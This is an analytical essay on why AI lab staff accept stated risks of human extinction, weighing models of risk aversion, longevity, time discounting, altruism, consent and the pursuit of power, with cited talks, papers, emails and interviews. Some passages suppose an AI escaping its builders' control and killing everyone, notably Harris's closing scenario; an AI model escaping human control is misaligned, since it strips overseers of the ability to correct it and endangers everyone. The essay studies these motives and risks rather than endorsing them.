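Founders may be less risk averse than most people. Jones (2025) raises this possibility alongside the log-utility result in slides for a talk, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* He offers no evidence, but it is a reasonable guess about people who risk years of their lives on start-ups that usually fail. A large fortune also brings power and standing, which the model leaves out and which may have no upper limit.

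Money is a better explanation for a recruit who isn't rich yet. At the average $40,000 a year and a risk aversion of 2, sudden riches would be worth up to a 14 per cent chance of death. At $200,000 a year, the limit falls to about 3 per cent.

### What longer life adds

An AI that could make the economy grow at 10 per cent a year might also cure cancer and heart disease. To include such medical benefits, Jones built a second model, in which AI either kills everyone on arrival or delivers its benefits safely. He calculated the largest one-off risk worth taking under different assumptions. In the last column, the yearly death rate falls from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

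| Relative risk aversion | 10 per cent growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10 per cent growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly log utility) | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

For people with a risk aversion of 2 or 3, going from fast growth to unlimited consumption barely raises the risk they would accept. Halving the death rate multiplies that acceptable risk by six at a risk aversion of 2, and by fourteen at 3. Jones attributes this to lower mortality and extinction risk being "in the same units". People lose their lives whether cancer or AI kills them, so if AI reduces the risk of death from other causes by more than the risk it adds, their total risk of death falls.

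Most of the increase comes directly from the extra years. Jones gives later years slightly less weight than earlier ones, and on his numbers halving the death rate makes the future worth a third more. That alone gives a break-even risk of 25 per cent, even if incomes don't rise.

The prospect of a much longer life can therefore explain risks that money can't. The woman who spends $400,000 a year and would refuse a 2 per cent risk of death for any sum might accept a 20 per cent risk for another century of life, because she is short of years rather than money. Money can't justify Musk's stated odds of 10 to 20 per cent at ordinary levels of risk aversion, but a doubled lifespan could. Musk may not reason this way, but someone who gives those odds could do so without contradiction.

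### Surgery or Russian roulette

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose *Superintelligence* Jacob Coxon read at school, has taken the argument from longevity much further. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass. Without the operation, the patient will probably die within months, though his risk on any one day is small. The operation might kill him, but if it works he gains many years in better health. Bostrom argues that humanity is in a similar position because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will die too unless something changes. He thinks this comparison is better than the one critics often make between the labs and people playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives.

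His first calculation is a simple comparison of life expectancy if superintelligence is launched immediately and if it is never launched. World life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so the average person has roughly 40 years left. If superintelligence could hold everyone's death rate at that of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07 per cent a year, people would live for 1/0.0007, or about 1,400, years on average. Launching then gives a longer expected life if (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is more than 40, so any risk *p* below about 97 per cent is low enough. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would be 33 per cent.

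Bostrom labels these figures "acceptable" risks in his table headings, so readers understandably took him to be recommending them. When one of them said so, he replied that calling a 97 per cent risk acceptable could be highly misleading. He said the calculation shows only that life expectancy goes up and ignores much else that matters, such as who gains and whether the thousandth year of life is worth as much as the fortieth. He also says in the paper itself that he is not advocating any particular policy.

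Whether such a gamble pays depends heavily on how much a person values later years. Bostrom observes that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, although the expected number of years is the same either way. He therefore adds a version in which extra years gradually lose value, using a typical estimate from health economics. The correction is mild. Applied directly to years of life, it implies that a person would accept a 40 per cent chance of immediate death to double her remaining life, and a 93 per cent chance to live 1,400 years.

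A more cautious person might value her remaining life only 10 per cent more each time its length doubled. She would refuse a risk of death above 9 per cent for one doubling. Going from 40 years to 1,400 is about five doublings, which makes the long life worth 63 per cent more to her, so her break-even risk is 39 per cent. If she also thinks that surviving superintelligence would give her only a one-in-ten chance of such a life, her break-even risk falls to 6 per cent. Together, these two ordinary doubts lower the break-even risk from 97 per cent to less than Hubinger's estimate of the danger. Longevity justifies the odds that lab staff quote only if a person wants a very long life and is fairly confident that AI will deliver one.

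### The option to wait

The 97 per cent figure comes from comparing an immediate launch with no launch ever. A heart patient can usually also put off the operation until surgeons get better at it, at the risk of dying in the meantime. Most of Bostrom's paper is about this choice. He supposes that safety research removes a fixed fraction of the AI risk each year while people go on dying at the usual rate, then calculates how long to wait.

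The best delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* are mostly short. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the best delay is about eight months. If it starts at 50 per cent, the best delay is nine years, and at 5 per cent it is best to launch at once. Delays are longest when the risk falls at a moderate rate, because a fast fall makes a long wait unnecessary and a very slow one makes it nearly pointless. Bostrom also calculates the delays assuming that life after superintelligence is twice as good, that later years count for less and that people discount the future. With the same yearly fall in risk, the best delay is then about one year for a starting risk of 20 per cent and about eight years for 50 per cent.

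These results depend heavily on the death rate while people wait. Bostrom sets it at 2.5 per cent a year, which, if constant, gives an average of 40 more years of life. That may be a reasonable world average, but it is far too high for most office workers. Suppose that a researcher's chance of dying in the next year is 0.2 per cent, about three times Bostrom's figure for healthy people in their early twenties, and that she puts the AI risk at 20 per cent. If superintelligence arrives now, she has an 80 per cent chance of surviving. If it arrives in a year, her chance is 0.998 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the AI risk by then. Leaving discounting aside, waiting is better if *p* has fallen below 19.84 per cent, a cut of only 0.16 points, compared with about two points at Bostrom's death rate. If she also counts the year she lives while waiting, a cut of 0.09 points is enough.

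Anyone who thinks that an extra year of work could not cut a 20 per cent risk to 19.8 per cent must have a very low opinion of safety research. The same researcher would want to wait much longer than a year. Suppose that the AI risk falls by a tenth of its current level each year and that her own death rate doubles every eight years, as it roughly does for adults. She would then do best to wait about 13 years, until the AI risk is around 5 per cent, whereas Bostrom's average person would wait eight months.

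The hope of a much longer life can justify the gamble without justifying haste. Someone who builds AI because she wants to live for centuries has an excellent reason to want it built slowly, if slowing down lowers the total risk. A single lab's delay may not lower it if rival labs carry on.

Delay is harder to justify for the old and the ill. For a person with a 6 per cent chance of dying this year, the same delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk from AI by about five percentage points. Bostrom says that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are comfortable and safe. A healthy, well-paid researcher in her twenties is about as well placed to wait as anyone. She might want to hurry for the sake of her parents or the 170,000 people who die each day, but her reason would then be their survival rather than her own.

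Bostrom has an argument for haste that applies to the young as well. He expects safety research to go much faster once engineers can test the finished system, so a month of delay at that stage would improve safety more than a month today. He advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the capability quickly and then pausing before full deployment, perhaps for some months or a few years, depending on test results. This might be good advice, but until it was time to pause, a lab that followed it would look the same as a lab that never meant to. Bostrom also says that the leading developer is currently a few months ahead, and a pause by one company would end when a competitor caught up.

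He lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Development could move to less scrupulous countries or into secret military programmes. Computing power could build up during the pause and make the eventual jump more sudden. A temporary halt could also become a permanent ban, and then everyone alive would die at the usual age. Each is a reason to doubt that waiting would cut the risk by the required amount. For a young person, the required reduction is so small that the doubts would have to be strong to justify not waiting.

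Medicine could also improve without superintelligence, in which case fewer people would die during a delay. Bostrom imagines becoming confident that ordinary research would slow age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years. It might then make sense to put off superintelligence for 50 years, since no more people would die in that time than die in ten years now. Some readers complained that he never estimates how likely such progress is, though it directly affects how much anyone needs AI to live longer.

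### Whose gamble it is

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the position Bostrom and Amodei argue for in recent papers "abhorrent". One of his objections is that Bostrom counts only people alive today. Bostrom says so openly and leaves future generations for later work, but Häggström thinks this restriction lets him disown reckless conclusions as mere results of a calculation. Häggström also objects that nobody has asked the people whose lives are at stake, whereas a patient consents to surgery. He concedes that requiring unanimous consent would amount to a ban, and suggests that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

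These objections concern the morality of the gamble. A selfish person could accept both and still find that the odds suited her, so neither restores the preference premise for her. They matter for a builder who cares about other people. Jones admits that his model treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, since each individual's chance of dying is the same, and that many people feel extinction is worse. One of Bostrom's readers objected that, by the same arithmetic, it would be a good bargain to kill 97 per cent of people so that the remaining 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that killing people at random may differ morally from letting a technology develop, even if the numbers match.

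Concern for later generations can count for or against the gamble. Jones finds that if AI brings unlimited wealth but doesn't lengthen lives, giving the future more weight pushes the acceptable risk towards zero. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90 per cent, because every later generation lives longer too. But the choice here is again between launching now and never launching. People born in the 2100s would lose very little if superintelligence came twenty years later, and they would gain a great deal if the delay made their existence more likely.

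Häggström's remaining objection does concern self-interest. He thinks most people do not want what Bostrom's calculations assume they want. If an average person were asked what chance of dying in 2030 she would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, he writes, she would not say 95 per cent, or 20, or even 1, but would find the question absurd. He may well be right about the average person, though people often find a question absurd because they have never considered it, and many who call a very long life unappealing are probably imagining a very long old age. Lab staff are also not average, since some have spent years among people who discuss the end of ageing as an engineering problem. The wish for a much longer life explains the conduct of those who have it, but surveys of the general public would not show how many of them work at the labs.

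### Paying for better odds

People who accept a gamble with their lives still have reason to make it safer. In his 2025 work on existential risk, Jones calculated how much people should be willing to pay to make AI safer, counting only those alive today. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual American GDP per person. If the danger is spread over two decades, that comes to about 5 per cent of GDP a year. Jones estimates that during the Covid pandemic the United States in effect spent 4 per cent of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent.

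How much to spend on safety depends not only on willingness to pay but also on whether the money would reduce the risk. In Jones's central case the extinction risk is 1 per cent, and spending a year's GDP on safety would lower it to 0.75 per cent. Nobody knows the true values, so he ran ten million simulations with inputs drawn at random, including an extinction risk between zero and 2 per cent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65 per cent of the runs, and zero in 33 per cent, where the risk was too small or the spending did too little to justify any. When he allowed risks of up to 10 per cent, the average rose to 20.7 per cent of GDP.

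The ranges are guesses, and a reader who thinks that money can't buy alignment will conclude that the right amount to spend is zero, whatever the danger. But Jones finds that the world spends too little, even though he assumes much smaller risks than people at the labs quote and gives no weight to future generations. He told Stanford GSB (2026), the business school where he teaches, that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

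The longevity motive makes low spending on safety harder to understand. A person who hopes to live for centuries has more to lose than one who expects forty more years, so she should pay more for each percentage point of risk removed. Part of the explanation is that Jones calculates what everyone together should spend. A lab that spends another billion dollars on safety pays all of it, while the benefit is shared among eight billion people, so a selfish owner could believe every number in the model and still spend far less than Jones calculates.

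## Discounting one's own death

A death that is some years off may matter less to a person than her life now. If it matters little enough, she can believe the warnings and still keep building AI for what she gets from the work in the meantime. The preference premise would then be false of her, even if she had no hope of living for centuries. *Making Sense of the Death Race* includes a cynical version of this idea, that people at the labs "might as well get rich before they die", though Yudkowsky and Soares think such explanations are somewhat overdone.

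### What a later death costs

Economists describe this kind of impatience with a discount rate, the yearly rate at which a person gives less weight to later benefits and harms. If the rate is *ρ*, a year of life that is *t* years away has the weight

*D*(*t*) = 1/(1 + *ρ*)^*t*, or e^(−*ρt*) when the discounting is continuous.

This is exponential discounting, in which the weight falls by the same proportion every year. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, a year of life a decade from now counts for about 61 per cent as much as the present one. At 20 per cent, it counts for 14 per cent. Paul Samuelson proposed the formula in 1937 and called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people behave this way. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) says economists adopted it anyway because it was simple.

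Suppose a researcher has 40 equally good years left, and AI kills her in five years' time. Without discounting, she loses 35 years out of 40, or 88 per cent of the value of her remaining life. With continuous discounting, the share she loses is

(e^(−5*ρ*) − e^(−40*ρ*)) / (1 − e^(−40*ρ*)),

which is about 74 per cent at a rate of 5 per cent and about 37 per cent at 20 per cent. Steep discounting therefore shrinks the loss a good deal but doesn't remove it. At 20 per cent, a one-in-ten chance of dying in year five is still as bad for her as spending the next ten weeks unconscious. At 5 per cent, it is as bad as losing the next 16 months.

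Enjoyable work could make up for this. If her job makes the next five years 10 per cent better than they would otherwise be, and she discounts at 20 per cent, the job is worth an added 17 per cent chance of dying at the end of them. It would therefore be worth taking at the odds Hubinger quotes, even if her own work caused all of the danger. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the same job is worth an added risk of only 3.4 per cent. Whether discounting can explain her conduct therefore depends on her discount rate.

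### The rates people apply to their own lives

Most measurements of how people discount their own health or life give rates well below 20 per cent. *Discounting health and money* (Attema, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2018) reports interviews with 505 people aged 30 to 50 in the Paris region. Interviewers asked each person to imagine 20 years of mild but continuous back pain, and to choose between relief at the start and relief at the end. A computer adjusted the lengths of the two periods of relief until the person found them about equally good. Someone who didn't discount would find the first ten years of relief as good as the last ten. The median discount rate was 2.2 per cent a year, at which the first nine years of relief are about as good as the last eleven. For money, the median was 6.5 per cent.

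That evidence concerns back pain rather than death, and the choices were hypothetical. *Willingness to Pay for Mortality Risk Reductions* (Alberini, Cropper and colleagues, 2006) is closer to the AI builders' case. It asked Canadians and Americans what they would pay to lower their risk of dying. People aged 40 to 60 would pay over 60 per cent less if the benefit was delayed by 10 to 30 years. Discounting at 5 per cent a year for 20 years produces a reduction of about that size. The implied annual discount rates were 3.0 to 8.6 per cent in Canada and 1.3 to 5.6 per cent in the United States.

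Frederick and colleagues list six older studies of how people value years of life, five of them based on real choices, which found discount rates from zero to 17 per cent. They also warn against trusting any single figure. Across all the goods researchers had studied, from money to rice, the estimates ran from minus 6 per cent to infinity, and the range had not narrowed in a quarter of a century.

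People may discount their own death at a low rate, because death is a very large loss, and people discount large amounts less than small ones and losses less than gains. In an experiment by the economist Richard Thaler, people were indifferent between $15 now and $60 in a year, and between $3,000 now and $4,000 in a year, which implies discount rates of 139 and 29 per cent. However, findings about a few thousand dollars may not hold for one's life.

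Some apparent impatience is a preference for certainty. Frederick and colleagues describe an experiment in which 82 per cent of people preferred 100 Dutch florins immediately to 110 in a month. When both payments had a 50 per cent chance of arriving, 39 per cent chose the earlier one. A lab salary is certain and death from AI is only possible, so a researcher who gives more weight to the salary may not be discounting the future at all.

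Lab staff could be unusually impatient, but this is doubtful because patience tends to go with higher income and wealth, and many people at the labs are rich. But Attema and colleagues note that people who discount money steeply often don't discount health steeply, and vice versa. A founder who waited ten years for her shares to pay off might therefore still care little about being alive at 60. A few of the Paris respondents had discount rates above 69 per cent, so steep discounting may well explain some individuals' choices.

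People also have reason to give later years less weight if they may not live to see them. John Rae, a Scottish economist, wrote in 1834 that "Sailors and soldiers are prodigals", because men in hazardous occupations have less reason to save. Fear of AI could have the same effect, though it would be small at the odds most lab staff quote. Someone who thinks that other labs have a 10 per cent chance of killing her within ten years, whatever she does, should add about one percentage point to her yearly discount rate, or about seven if she puts that chance at 50 per cent.

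### Present bias

Exponential discounting treats the step from today to next year like the step from year ten to year eleven. Many people seem to give extra weight to whatever happens now, which economists call present bias. The usual formula adds one number, *β*, which is less than 1:

*D*(0) = 1, and *D*(*k*) = *β* × *δ*^*k* for every later period *k*,

where *δ* is the ordinary yearly discount factor, 1/(1 + *ρ*). Cheung, Tymula and Wang, in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, combined 86 studies and estimated *β* at 0.94 for money and 0.75 for other rewards.

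A present bias of *β* = 0.75 reduces the value a person places on everything in the future by a quarter. The reduction is the same for a death in five years as for one in thirty, so it doesn't make the later death any easier to ignore. A researcher with this much present bias would still care a great deal about being killed.

Present bias is better at explaining why someone who means to resign keeps putting it off. Suppose she faces an amount *c* of stress and awkwardness on the day she resigns, and each month she stays adds *d* to the harm she expects later. If she resigns today, she bears all of *c* now. If she plans to resign next month, the stress counts for only 0.75*c*, but she adds 0.75*d* of later harm. Ignoring ordinary discounting over one month, she waits whenever *d* is less than a third of *c*. Next month she faces the same choice and waits again. She may stay for years without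 ever having wanted to, in which case the rationality premise is the one that fails. Frederick and colleagues report that such severe procrastination can arise even in people who only slightly underestimate their future lack of self-control.

The same bias could also stop people from launching a dangerous AI, because a person who cares more about today than about any later day has a strong reason not to do something that might kill her today. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the decision to launch with getting into cold water. A swimmer who has decided to go in may balk at the edge, and a developer could decide "not today" every time the launch date arrived. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay.

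### The conflict with wanting a much longer life

Most of the benefit of living for 1,400 years comes after the age at which people now die, so a person who discounts the future steeply has little reason to want those extra years. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the extra 1,360 years are worth only 16 per cent as much as the first 40. The break-even risk for exchanging 40 certain years for 1,400 is very close to e^(−40*ρ*), where *ρ* is the discount rate, at any of the positive rates below.

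| Yearly discount rate | Added risk of death in year five worth taking for five years that are 10 per cent better | Risk of immediate death worth taking for 1,400 years instead of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4% | 97% |
| 2.2 per cent | 2.2% | 41% |
| 5 per cent | 3.4% | 14% |
| 20 per cent | 17% | 0.03% |

The more heavily a person discounts the future, the more risk she should accept for good years before the danger, and the less she should accept for a long life after it. The two explanations therefore can't both be strong for the same person. A researcher who would risk her life for another thousand years must care about the distant future, so she can't also be indifferent to dying in five years. At the median discount rate from Paris, the longevity motive is still strong and the discounting explanation is weak.

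The last column assumes that she knows how long she will live. If she instead had the same chance of dying every year, as in Bostrom's model, she would gain some safety straight away, and the break-even risk would be 32 per cent at a discount rate of 5 per cent and 11 per cent at 20 per cent. But the death rate in that model is too high for most lab staff.

An impatient person could still want AI very much if it improved her life at once. If every year after its arrival were twice as good, someone who discounted the future at 20 per cent would accept a 50 per cent risk of immediate death. Bostrom notes that discounting favours a later launch if AI only lengthens life, but can favour an earlier one if AI also makes life much better. For a founder who is already rich, the improvement would have to come from something other than money.

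### As the date comes nearer

If people kept building mainly because the danger was far away, they should have become more cautious as it approached. Suppose someone in 2015 would otherwise have lived another 50 years but expected AI to kill her in 30. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, that death would have taken 15 per cent of the value of her remaining life. At 20 per cent, it would have taken about a quarter of 1 per cent, so she could reasonably have ignored it. By 2026 she would otherwise have about 40 years left. If she now expects to die in five, as some of the recent warnings suggest she might, she stands to lose 74 per cent at the lower rate or 37 per cent at the higher one, as calculated earlier. At the higher rate, her loss is about 150 times what it was in 2015.

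The discounting explanation was therefore much stronger in 2015 than it is now. It also implies that the people who discount most steeply should have changed their behaviour most. The public warnings and pauses of 2026 suggest that some people at the labs did become more cautious. But most of the staff stayed, and the labs went on to train more powerful models. One would expect a larger change if people had been calm mainly because the danger was far off.

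The evidence doesn't settle the matter, because much else changed over those eleven years. The work became far better paid. More companies joined the race, so a researcher could more easily believe that her departure would make no difference. Many people at the labs in 2026 were not there in 2015, and those who were may have changed their minds about how likely disaster is. The new caution may also have come from seeing what the models could do, which would frighten people whether or not they discounted their own deaths. Present bias is even harder to test this way. It makes a death next year weigh only slightly more than a death in five years, so if it were the only cause, people might not become much more cautious until the last moment.

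### Vague deaths and large numbers

A person can also neglect a distant death because she can't picture it. The Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk wrote in 1889 that people form "a more or less incomplete picture of our future wants". Psychologists now study this as psychological distance, the sense that an event is remote from one's own here and now. Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope (1998), in *The Role of Feasibility and Desirability Considerations in Near and Distant Future Decisions*, asked people to describe everyday activities they imagined doing either tomorrow or next year. Those who imagined doing them next year wrote more about an activity's purpose and less about its practical details.

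Someone who discounts her death can picture it clearly and still decide that the next five years matter more. A more vivid description wouldn't change her mind, but an earlier date might. Someone who has only a vague sense of her death might change her mind after a bereavement or an alarming test result, even if the expected date stayed the same. Her preferences are intact, so either the premise about belief or the premise about rationality fails. Coxon's description of his colleagues at OpenAI fits vagueness better than discounting.

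Scope neglect is insensitivity to the size of a harm, such as the number of deaths. William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to stop birds drowning in oil ponds (*Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation*, 1993). The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Yudkowsky remarked on how calmly people discuss human extinction, and that calm may be an extreme case of scope neglect.

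People do sometimes consider how many lives they could save, though. Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994), in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, surveyed 3,000 households about saving other people's lives. The median respondent thought that saving six people 25 years from now, or 45 people 100 years from now, was as good as saving one today. Those answers imply discount rates of about 7 per cent a year over 25 years and 4 per cent a year over 100.

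*Making Sense of the Death Race* calls Amodei's cheerfulness about his own odds "a radical case of scope neglect". Scope neglect may describe a failure to feel the deaths of eight billion people, but it doesn't explain why someone building AI would risk her own life, even if she gave no thought to anyone else's.

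## Aims that people put above their own survival

A firefighter who goes into a burning house may care a great deal about the years she has left, but somebody else's life matters more to her than her own safety. If people who build AI value an aim that highly, the preference premise is false of them. But a firefighter who dies may still save the person in the house, whereas an AI that kills everyone also kills the people its builders hoped to help. A builder who would die for an aim therefore has to ask whether it could still be fulfilled if everyone else died too.

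### Ending disease and poverty

The heads of the labs often say that they are building AI for the good of others. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, mentioned in Value the Markets' *AI Apocalypse?*, described how AI could transform the world if things go well. Tangermann's *AI Likely to Increase Inequality, Sam Altman Admits* reports that Altman wrote in February 2025 that people could now imagine "a world where we cure all diseases" and have more time for their families. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said in 2023 that he was "haunted" by how late the industrial revolution reached the places where he grew up, and that he wanted something even bigger to reach everyone. But Pillay's *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders* (2025) reports that he also said he was not at all worried about human-level AI arriving fast, so he does not seem to believe that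 AI could kill him.

Someone who acts purely for others gives her own life no more weight than any of the other eight billion, which makes her own death easy to accept. But she still gives the other deaths full weight, so altruism can explain why she would risk her life only if she also thinks the gamble is good for everyone else.

The gamble may be better for the world's poor than for a well-paid researcher, because Jones's formulas imply that poor people should accept more risk in exchange for wealth than rich people should. At a risk aversion of 2, the highest acceptable risk rises from 14 per cent for someone who spends $40,000 a year to 57 per cent for someone who spends $10,000. The formulas break down for the very poor, because they imply that life on less than about $5,700 a year isn't worth living, and billions of people who live on less would disagree. Still, a researcher who would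 refuse a 10 per cent risk on her own behalf might accept it on behalf of the world's poor. She would have to believe that the wealth would reach them, but Altman himself wrote in the same post that greater equality "does not seem technologically determined".

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept for the sake of advanced AI. He puts his own at 2 per cent, reasoning that other dangers threaten humanity anyway and AI might avert them. That is well below the odds that Hubinger and Musk quote. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If each release carried a 2 per cent chance of extinction, the total chance would exceed 50 per cent after 35 releases.

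An altruist counts the benefit of safety work to other people, so she should want to spend more on it than someone who wants a longer life only for herself, and closer to the very large sums that Jones calculates. She should be happy for a rival to build superintelligence if the rival would do it more safely, and she should care who can afford the results. Altman's suggestion of a "compute budget" that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI fits this motive. The low spending on safety that Jones criticizes fits it less well, though a lab may worry that spending heavily would make it fall behind.

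### Whether other people have to agree

Truthdig's *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence* opens with an imaginary neighbour, Tom, whose chemistry experiment might help cure cancer or might level the apartment complex. The narrator calls the police. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1 per cent risk of killing them all. Altman, by contrast, has asked very few or perhaps none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking, Häggström writes.

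Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist who now campaigns about technology, said on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* in November 2025 that a co-founder of one of the most powerful AI companies would "clearly accelerate" if there were a 20 per cent chance that everyone dies and an 80 per cent chance of utopia. Harris did not name the co-founder. The podcast's host, Steven Bartlett, said he had heard almost the same story from a friend, according to the transcript in The Singju Post (2025), but both men may have been describing the same conversation.

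The best reply, which Häggström himself concedes, is that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban. The same requirement would have stopped the technological progress that made the world richer. A defender of the labs could add that delay also harms people who never agreed to it, such as someone who dies of cancer in 2031 because AI came too late to cure her.

This reply is enough to rule out requiring unanimous consent, but it doesn't entitle a company to decide alone. Governments often let firms impose small risks on strangers, but usually within limits that the firms don't set for themselves, and this risk isn't small. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means 8,000 deaths on average. A one-in-ten chance means 800 million. He would settle for elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it, and he points to polls suggesting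 that most people in the West want AI development to slow down.

An altruist who thinks only outcomes matter may go ahead without asking anyone, while one who thinks people should decide which risks they run would seek a vote and stop if she lost. In September 2026 Altman called for a federal framework of safety requirements, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Sam Altman Warns AI Could 'Lose Control' or Concentrate Power*. That would give the public some say over how labs build AI, but he did not propose letting voters decide whether labs should build it at all.

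### Wanting to see it happen

*Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes Musk explaining in June 2025 why he was building AI after years of warning against it. He said he had dragged his feet until he realised it was happening with or without him. Given the choice between being a spectator and a participant, he said, "I'd rather be a participant." He thought AI would most likely be good for humanity, but said that even if it wasn't, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen."

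In these remarks, Musk does not go as far as putting AI above his own survival. He assumes that AI will arrive whatever he does, which denies the effect premise. If so, he gives up nothing by wanting to watch. Only the wish to take part requires a lab, because a person who just wants to be alive when AI arrives has no reason to build it, unless she would otherwise die first.

Musk also still warns about AI. In April 2026 he told a jury that it "could kill us all", Fortune (2026) reported. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), he also testified that the only way to prevent this was to keep AI away from anyone trying to make money from it. He then acknowledged that his own company, xAI, is for-profit, so by that standard his participation adds to the danger.

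Scientists have described a strong pull toward doing what is technically possible. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, told a 1954 hearing on his security clearance that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only afterwards. Hinton used to paraphrase this when people asked how he could work on something dangerous, but the New York Times reported in 2023 that he no longer did. Oppenheimer also said, in a remark Häggström quotes, that scientists find deep things "because it was possible to find them". Altman echoed this in 2019 when he said that technology "happens because it is possible".

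Before Oppenheimer's project tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Three of them studied the question and judged it very unlikely, though their report called further work "highly desirable". But the physicists were far more confident of surviving than Hubinger is, and their country was at war, so the test is poor evidence of how much risk people will accept out of curiosity.

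Curiosity would have to be very strong to explain why people at the labs accept the risks they quote. For a researcher who has 40 equally good years left and doesn't discount the future, the work would have to make the next five years 70 per cent better than they would otherwise be to justify an added 10 per cent chance of dying at the end of them. A few scientists may value the most important discovery of their lives that much.

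A researcher with this motive would go wherever the best models and computers were, and wouldn't care much who owned them. She would want superintelligence to arrive in her lifetime, but would have less reason than someone who hoped to live for centuries to delay it until it was safe. She might also lose interest once she knew it could be built.

### Who would control it

OpenAI's founders worried from the beginning about who would gain power through AI. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 email in which Altman told Musk that humanity almost definitely couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". The next year Musk wrote that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that he feared its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI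 emails reveal a long history of mistrust*.

By 2017 OpenAI's founders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as people at most intellectual work. They discussed turning OpenAI into a for-profit company. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted most of the shares, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive, The Decoder reported. Two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote to him that this could give him "unilateral absolute control" over AGI. He had told them he didn't want such control, but they thought the negotiation had shown otherwise. He had also said that he needed to be chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he hated the job. They wrote that OpenAI's purpose was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", which Musk himself feared from Demis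 Hassabis (Tech Emails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). Musk replied that this was "the final straw" and that they should either leave or keep OpenAI a nonprofit.

The letter is good evidence of what Sutskever and Brockman suspected but weaker evidence of what Musk wanted, because they were bargaining with him and OpenAI had an interest in publishing emails that made him look bad. A federal jury sided with OpenAI in 2026, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). But the case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission, so the verdict doesn't settle who wanted power in 2017.

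Most of these emails express fear of somebody else's power. A person who fears a rival's control and a person who wants control for herself will both try to build powerful AI first, so racing alone doesn't show which motive someone has. If both were offered an arrangement under which nobody is in charge, the fearful person would probably accept it gladly and the ambitious one look for objections.

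Altman described the attraction of power in April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house. He wrote that AI has "a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it, and makes people do crazy things" (PC Gamer, *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it*). In *The Lord of the Rings*, the ring gives its owner enormous power and corrupts him. Altman's answer was to share the technology widely and "for no one to have the ring" (The Decoder, *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home*). In October he reportedly told employees that it would be terrible if one company's AI became powerful enough to eliminate its competitors, and that he preferred an independent global authority or a shared international laboratory (Antena 3, *Sam Altman avertizează asupra unui scenariu „îngrozitor” în cursa AI*). Nobody has set up such a body, so no lab leader has had to choose between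 joining it and staying ahead.

Power also differs from an aim that someone could die for, because the dead cannot hold it. Wanting power makes winning the gamble more valuable but doesn't make death easier to accept. Someone who wants power should therefore want an AI that obeys her, and should fund research into controlling it. Unlike an altruist, she would refuse to share the result.

### Being the one who built it

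Harris suggests that some builders can live with the thought of catastrophe because their own creation would replace humanity. Fame might seem to outlast them better than power would. In his November 2025 interview, he went through the possible outcomes as a lab's leader might see them. If the AI is safe and obedient, the leader becomes "God and emperor of the world". If it escapes control but is benevolent, things are still not that bad. If it kills everyone, Harris said, the leader is still "the one that birthed the digital God that replaced all of humanity", and "there's kind of ego in that".

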